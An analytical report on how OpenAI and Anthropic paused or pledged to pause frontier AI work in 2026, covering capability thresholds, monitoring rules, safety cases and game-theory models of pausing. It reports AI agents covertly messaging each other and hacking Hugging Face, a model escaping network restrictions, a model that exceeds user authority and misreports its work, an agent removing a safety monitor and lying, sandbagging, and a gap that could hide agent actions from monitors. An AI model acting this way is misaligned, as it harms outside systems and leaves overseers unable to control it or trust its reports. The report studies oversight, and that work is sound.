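Like CAST's board, OpenAI had set a written threshold in advance. Its threshold was for model capabilities, and a new model, Astra, came close to it in August 2026. OpenAI's models also broke into other organisations' systems that summer, but the company's published rules did not require a halt for misconduct. Between July and October, OpenAI stopped parts of its work on advanced models several times, sometimes because of the threshold and sometimes at its own discretion.

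| What OpenAI halted | How the problem came to light | Did a published rule require the halt? | Who judged it safe to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: research work in which models ran code or used the internet | The victim's announcement and an OpenAI security alert | No | OpenAI, one job at a time |
| August: work on Astra that lacked stronger security | Tests of hacking ability | In effect, yes | OpenAI |
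| August: two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest run until 28 August | The July break-in and the tests of Astra | In part | OpenAI |
| September: training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | An automated monitor | No | OpenAI |
| October: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release | No | Nobody yet, as of 18 November |

None of these halts began with a model reporting a fault to its overseers. But OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so the September alert may have been based partly on what the model wrote.

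### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

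OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in hacking:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

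The framework's trigger for halting is fairly firm because evaluators can test for these abilities, although they still have to decide how many systems count as "many". The company's leaders have more discretion over when to resume, because no number defines when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its August and September announcements about Astra.

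### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on this and similar models found ways to message each other and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of their environments.

One internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the routes it knew about, and allowed hacking tests to resume. The leaders handling the outage decided to resume without knowing about the agents' message board or understanding its significance. This was the most important fact for their decision, and colleagues had seen it about six weeks earlier.

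The agents soon restored their message board and internet access. Some were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and they searched other companies' systems for answers. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

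Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised a security alert about unusual use of internal credentials, and investigators connected the two on 20 July.

The agents disclosed a lot about their behavior in their chains of thought. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. Others called it unethical and refused to take part. But OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, so the admissions did not trigger an alert. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The monitor would probably do less well on a new kind of incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring.

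OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model's weights, and paused research in which its advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, and reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. The company also tightened its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. Clearer escalation rules might have made the biggest difference in May, when someone had seen the problem but the people able to stop the tests had not heard about it.

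### The August pauses

Astra had played no part in the break-in, but by 7 August OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is sensible when the threshold exists to prevent harm during development. Getting proof would have required OpenAI to keep running a possibly Critical model under weaker security. Of all OpenAI's halts, this one came closest to following a stopping criterion set in advance.

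On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe.

The company gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons, so the pause doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about either one alone. The framework required safeguards for a Critical model, but it did not require a two-week pause across several models. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that chief executive Sam Altman linked the decision to a commitment to intervene when abilities began to outpace safety work. OpenAI has worded that commitment as a promise to slow or stop work that "would pose an unacceptable safety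 risk". Someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, so the promise doesn't settle when OpenAI must halt work.

OpenAI said the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but published no total. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends, which gives the company a lasting reason to want less monitoring.

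Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had good reason to do this, since the framework contained little about misconduct during training. But changing a threshold just as a model reaches it removes some of the protection that comes from setting it in advance.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after saying it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that new safety and security requirements were now in place but did not report what the smaller runs had shown.

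In the same announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

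When OpenAI announced the designation, it also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the designation did not stop anything. The rollout began two days later. The company had already paused Astra projects in August because the model might meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI published some of the evidence for its judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was replacing as OpenAI's top model. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although further safeguards might have caught them. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models a very hard problem and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

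That is a striking improvement, and the second test measures misconduct directly. But OpenAI did not give the number of runs in its announcement, and a model that recognised the bait would also pass. The company made the final judgement itself, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI also adopted a much smaller stopping rule that summer. Its new monitoring begins with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and actions across the session. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects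 them to pause the activity.

The rule matters most when the responders are unsure, because it leads them to pause the agent. Without it, they might wait for proof of wrongdoing, and the agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

Suppose 100 such alerts include 5 real breaches. Within 30 minutes, the responders confirm 3 breaches and clear 80 of the 95 false alarms, leaving 17 alerts unresolved. Pausing only for confirmed breaches would let 2 real breaches continue, while also pausing for unresolved alerts would stop those 2 but require 17 more pauses. Pausing by default when unsure is worthwhile if letting a breach continue is more than 8.5 times as bad as a pause, which is almost certainly true for an agent that may be breaking into someone else's systems.

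This is fully a precommitted stopping criterion, although a limited one. It avoids the problem with halting a release after every confession, because a mistaken pause interrupts one activity that staff can restart. Responders also don't have to agree on how bad the harm would be, because whoever wrote the rule already made that judgement.

A default for handling alerts only helps when the monitor raises one, though. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports results from a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught in ten trials, and only 8 were caught every time. OpenAI's monitor may be better or worse.

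OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An automatic stop would be faster than any team of responders, provided that it worked.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report at length. The model had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions that let it send questions to a public chatbot. It began with a test question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more, most of them containing clues from its task.

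OpenAI's incident report dates the escape to 20 September, but some news reports give a different date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because someone dropped a zero. Only 20 September fits the company's count of 11 days between the start of the pause and the restart on 1 October.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automated monitor detected the escape and raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

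OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. When a system built to stop dangerous runs doesn't stop one, people may reasonably assume there is a reason. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute default to apply, the responders should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape, roughly two hours earlier than they did. A default like this needs someone who knows the decision is theirs, even when an automatic system should already have stopped the run.

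The escape, in which a chatbot answered some questions, did little harm. OpenAI nevertheless stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It explained that its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had turned out to be false.

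An example with invented numbers shows why this could justify such a large halt. Suppose one run in 100 gets past the network restrictions, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. An escape would then go unnoticed in one run in 1,000. If the restrictions have a gap that any model can find, only the monitor is left, and the figure could rise to one in ten. That would be a hundred times the risk the company had accepted, even if the first escape did no harm.

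OpenAI then found reasons to doubt the second assumption too. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitor had rated some of them less severely than it should have. In some cases, the alert was in effect dismissed because the agent did not get the information it requested, which suggested it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the closed environment.

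OpenAI had not published a rule that required the wider pause. The safety case came close, because it recorded the conditions the work depended on, but someone still had to decide that a false assumption in one run should stop the others. A company more anxious to keep training could have fixed the gap, pointed to the trivial questions and continued.

The press also disagreed about the cause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, connects the pause to incidents involving US government websites that OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. Those disclosures may have added to the pressure to pause, but OpenAI's own report gives the escape as the reason. The report is better evidence because the conditions for resuming match the escape.

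OpenAI also abandoned training of the model that escaped, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", and planned a new run with additional work on alignment. Because the model had misbehaved despite being penalised for it in training, responding only by adding a penalty would have repeated a measure that had just failed.

### Restarting without the internet

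OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. Publishing these conditions before the results came in was an improvement on the restart of its long-running model earlier that summer, when it announced only afterwards that the safeguards had caught "considerably more". But the second condition didn't specify what results the red-teaming had to produce.

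In the tests, teams of OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how staff had set up the company's services, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

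OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There might still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that is easy to exploit but likely to trigger an alert. In the second case, safety would depend on the monitor and on somebody stopping the run promptly, and the stop had failed in September. The risk may still be acceptable, given how hard the company's strongest models had tried to get out. But OpenAI didn't publish a maximum acceptable risk, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to deciding the risk was too high.

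OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. The escaped model was already meant to have none, so the ban alone would not have stopped it. The more important change is in how OpenAI enforces the ban. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of isolation, one of which cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. A model that escaped from one environment would still have to get through another barrier.

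OpenAI explained the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review they did earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organizations found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

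OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers said they had not verified this. Their review was separate from the September incident, so they were not casting doubt on the repairs made during the pause. But OpenAI's word is the only evidence that it closed a gap in its monitoring, when its case for safe training relied heavily on monitoring. METR and Redwood could have checked the repairs with modest effort, as they already knew where the weaknesses were.

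### The release that OpenAI called off

While training was still paused, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it announced on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October as the successor to the Astra model it had launched a few weeks before. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done.

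So the fault was partly in how the model reported on its own work. In the PocketOS and Anthropic cases, overseers had to decide how much to believe a model's account of a particular incident. Here, OpenAI measured how honestly a model described its work and treated the result as a reason not to release the model. Testers can find this fault only by comparing the model's account with a record of its actions, because the model's answer to a question about its honesty would be another self-report.

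A higher rate of missed reports also makes every other fault more dangerous. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of sessions. If it tells the user nine times out of ten, users remain unaware of the problem in one session in 1,000. If it tells them only half the time, that rises to five in 1,000, so nobody has a chance to correct five times as many problems, even though the agent misbehaves no more often. According to accounts of its tests, GPT-6.1 Astra got worse both at staying within its authority and at reporting when it hadn't, so the effects would multiply.

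Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for reporting its work to users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became hard. The two results may be connected, because persistence makes a model more useful but may also lead it to push past limits it should respect. The agents behind the July break-in also rarely gave up, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because the company removed exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure.

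OpenAI did not publish the bar, the model's scores or the margin by which it missed. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which do not include deceptive reporting, so no published criterion required this halt, though an internal standard may have. Jain's remark that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment suggests that people weighed the result against the model's benefits. Jain explained the decision in public, but neither Rai nor NDTV Profit identifies who made it. Under the framework, the company's leaders normally make such decisions.

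The halt had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, and that OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was about to start. But OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so customers lost nothing they already had. Releasing a deceptive model would also have been unusually risky that week, because a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models unless outsiders had verified their safety.

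The decision to shelve Astra shows that a company can hold back a nearly finished product over alignment failures, without a rule forcing it to and before any customer is harmed. That is stronger evidence of resolve than the September pause, which followed an actual escape. But because OpenAI was under pressure both for and against a launch, the decision can't show what it would do if its own test results were the only reason to hold back.

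The case also shows the risk of assuming that each model will be better aligned than the last. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month, it had found that the planned successor did worse on some of the same measures.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. If a later version passes the tests, new tests not used in the retraining would help show whether it has become more honest. On 18 November, OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

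### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case of the kind that other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use.

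A stopping criterion lets work continue until evidence of danger appears, whereas a safety case requirement blocks work until someone has argued that it is safe. The requirement would apply the same principle to a whole training run that the 30-minute default applies to a single alert. It would matter most for faults that neither people nor the model have noticed, because a lack of recorded faults would no longer be enough to let a run proceed.

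A safety case can also supply stopping criteria. If the developer lists every assumption the case depends on and commits to halting when one fails, a pause like the one in September would follow automatically, and leaders would not have to decide on it under pressure. Each assumption would need to be specific enough for an observation to contradict it, such as "the model cannot reach the live internet". A claim like "our safeguards are adequate" is too vague to test this way.

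The September escape happened under a safety case that relied on the network restrictions working, and nobody noticed a gap in them until a model found it. People who want a run to go ahead may overlook weak assumptions in the argument for it, and a long document can make its conclusion look more certain than it is. An independent reviewer with time to attack the argument would help, especially one who could refuse permission for the run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledged that new abilities emerge with each generation of models, so safety cases for them are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

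By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation's board, which leaves the company free to decide when to involve them. The review requirement does not bind other developers, and OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

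## Anthropic's written pledge to pause and its withdrawal

In 2023, Anthropic promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, without citing any newly discovered flaw in a model.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which drew on a framework Paul Christiano was helping to develop. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required certain security measures before training could continue, and others before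 release.

Anthropic promised to pause scaling, hold back new releases, or both, whenever its progress in scaling got ahead of its capacity to carry out the safety measures for the level in question. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through more computing power or better methods.

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning when a model's abilities were slightly below the level that concerned the company. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, staff had to pause training and investigate. They could resume if they showed that the test was too cautious and wrote a better one. Otherwise, training would stay paused until they had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. This was a fully precommitted stopping criterion, unlike the boundary in the CAST drug trial, which was only advisory.

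Anthropic also said it would measure risk against a world without other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It expected to loosen the restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, the company said that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and called the pledge to pause perhaps their most notable part.

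Anthropic later changed the wording but kept the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

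Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same kind of strong argument. It will then delay until its own safety matches theirs.

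Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

The new policy also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2023 policy, a warning meant a pause, and staff had to show that it was a false alarm before they could continue. Under version 3.0, the first promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, so it is free to continue if it is uncertain. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve it.

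In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It did so in the summer, pausing some training after Claude's break-ins, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic therefore continued to make halts after withdrawing the pledge, but its leaders were left to decide whether each one was worthwhile.

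### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

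In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

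The company also said it might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

In *The end of voluntary pauses*, Hashim objected that "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot". He has a point about the pause itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he saw no plausible way to reach the required security in time except by pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. Anthropic had originally pledged to do that. Karnofsky's argument is that keeping the pledge would have been a mistake, rather than impossible.

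He also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to stop or slow down, at great cost and, he believed, with little benefit to the public. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the new policy, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like".

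### The argument over binding yourself in advance

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a classic case for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People don't believe it and build houses anyway. Once the houses exist, defences are worth their cost, and the government builds them. Its plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out, even though the government's aims haven't changed. A law against building houses on the plain would work better than leaving the government free to choose.

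An AI company that promises to pause can have the same problem. If investors expect it to keep training, they fund it on that basis, and if staff expect a launch, they may leave safeguards until later. Pausing is then much harder than it would have been if everyone had believed the promise. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model acts rationally, but executives close to a launch may also be tired, afraid of a rival or attached to the project, which is another reason to write the rule while they are calm.

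Karnofsky had earlier promoted if-then commitments, under which a company would delay a model until the safeguards required for its abilities were ready. He credits Anthropic's version with greatly improving the company's protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, because the policy made many separate teams treat this protection as a requirement. He thinks most of the effect came from having a public goal that leaders supported, and he hopes that embarrassment over missing such a goal will be nearly as effective as the threat of a halt.

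The most familiar objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every flaw. Anthropic's 2023 thresholds covered weapons and self-copying, but not a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that the internet is a simulation. The objection is a weak argument against having any rule, because a company can follow one and still halt for other reasons, but it is a better argument against rules that specify the wrong remedy. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models took effort away from more ordinary security work. A company could reduce this risk by committing only to the halt and the evidence needed to end it, and letting its engineers choose the safeguards.

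People are also tempted to read rules narrowly. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic further narrowed the kinds of insider that its level 3 security had to withstand. It argued that the threats in question did not require protection against the excluded insiders. That may well be right, but the company was both setting the standard and deciding whether it had met it. An outside board, like those that monitor drug trials, could interpret the rule instead.

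Karnofsky's solution is to remove the automatic halt, so that Anthropic can describe the risks honestly in regular public reports. This probably makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. But Anthropic's leaders must then decide whether the danger justifies stopping, and the commercial pressure on that decision is just as strong.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can rewrite its own rules. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that the pledge had always really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still wanted to pause, because they could change the policy if they didn't. "That's not how commitments work," the critic wrote. Karnofsky replied that he had always seen the first version as a draft, and that a considered revision was better than abandoning the pledge at the last moment.

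Some revisions are sensible. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Withdrawing the central promise is a much bigger change, and the procedure allowed Anthropic to make it with its own board's approval after consulting the trustees. The new version took effect the day it was announced.

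A waiting period would help. If loosened rules applied only to models whose training began at least a year later, leaders could not use them to escape a threshold they were about to cross. Leaders could still repeal the waiting period, unless a law imposed it or changing it required an outside body's consent.

### Two companies deciding whether to pause

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a promise by one company is hard to keep. Companies A and B are each about to train a model for which neither has adequate safeguards. They compete for business worth 10 units. They share it equally if both pause or both continue, but a company that continues alone takes it all. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100 units. The chance of one is 6% if both continue, 4% if only one does, and zero if both pause. Subtracting the expected cost of a catastrophe from each company's share of the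 business gives these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −4, B: 6 |
| A continues | A: 6, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Both companies would rather pause together than continue together. But each does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

Suppose that only A has pledged to pause. B continues, so A gets −4 if it keeps the pledge and −1 if it breaks it. A will keep the pledge only if breaking it would bring further losses of more than 3 units, perhaps from lost trust, departing staff or legal penalties. A gives up little under the pledge until its models approach the threshold. It is tempted to break the pledge when the danger is real and B is still training.

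These payoffs leave out the effects on everyone else. In this example, A's pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 6% to 4%, which could be worth far more to the public than A loses by pausing. Anthropic's argument holds only if a pause would raise the chance instead, for example to 7% because B is careless and would be left alone at the front. Anthropic explained why this might happen but didn't estimate how likely it was, so its strongest argument for withdrawing the pledge rests on an untested prediction.

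A mutual pledge is easier to keep, because A gains only 1 unit by continuing if B really does pause. But each company needs a way to check on the other. Suppose they agree that each will pause for as long as the other does, and B secretly continues. Let *d* be the chance that A discovers this early enough to resume its own work. B then gets −1 if A catches it and 6 if A doesn't, so its expected payoff from cheating is:

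6 × (1 − *d*) − *d* = 6 − 7*d*

B gets 5 units by pausing honestly, so it does worse by cheating if *d* is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they miss most of it, as long as they catch the rest before the cheater has won the market. The companies also need to agree on what triggers the pause, and every serious competitor has to join the agreement.

Karnofsky doesn't think this kind of model fits the AI industry. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". If B in the example is such a company and thinks there is no risk of a catastrophe, it expects 5 units when both continue and 10 when it continues alone. Cheating then gives it 10 − 5*d*, which is more than 5 unless A is certain to catch it. A's threat to resume no longer deters B, so an outside authority has to impose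 a penalty.

Hashim wrote that voluntary pledges were supposed to help governments force every company to meet a minimum standard, but that this had not happened. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies. They disagree mainly about whether a company should keep its own promise in the meantime.

### Pachocki's shared limits

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which left the company to decide when that was necessary. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share. He based them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

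A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1 / *N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI measured its models on samples of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the log-perplexity figures, from which the perplexities below follow if OpenAI used natural logarithms:

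| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new abilities |

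Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Later limits would follow. He thinks AI could start producing a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would keep up.

This approach avoids part of the problem with unforeseen flaws because it limits the general progress that has tended to produce new abilities, so nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a similar idea to schedule its tests, and prediction error was one way to track how far a model had advanced.

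But the proposal is not yet a stopping criterion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that another developer had agreed, either in his post or in the first press report on it.

Companies would also struggle to check each other's scores, because they divide text into tokens differently, train on different data and use different test material. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the scores are not directly comparable. An outside body could test every model on the same secret text and score it per character instead of per token. Even then, a company that wanted to stay above the limit could train less on the kind of text in the test and build a model more capable than its score indicated.

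Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki acknowledges a more basic weakness, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Pachocki's limits would therefore need the "other measurements" he mentions, and he has not said how much each should count.

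### Whether a model's own report could trigger a halt

A model's self-disclosure would not normally trigger Anthropic's 2023 thresholds or Pachocki's proposed limits, because both depend on the model's capabilities and a confession is usually about its past actions. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The model's perplexity would have been the same if the agent had told the truth or left the monitor alone.

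A model's confession could have mattered under the 2023 policy if it concerned the tests themselves. Anthropic had promised to stop offering a model to new customers if it became clear that the model could pass a dangerous-ability test it had previously seemed to fail. If a model admitted failing a test on purpose, as some did in OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, its overseers would have had a strong reason to retest it, but the rule would not have required a halt until the new result showed that the model could pass.

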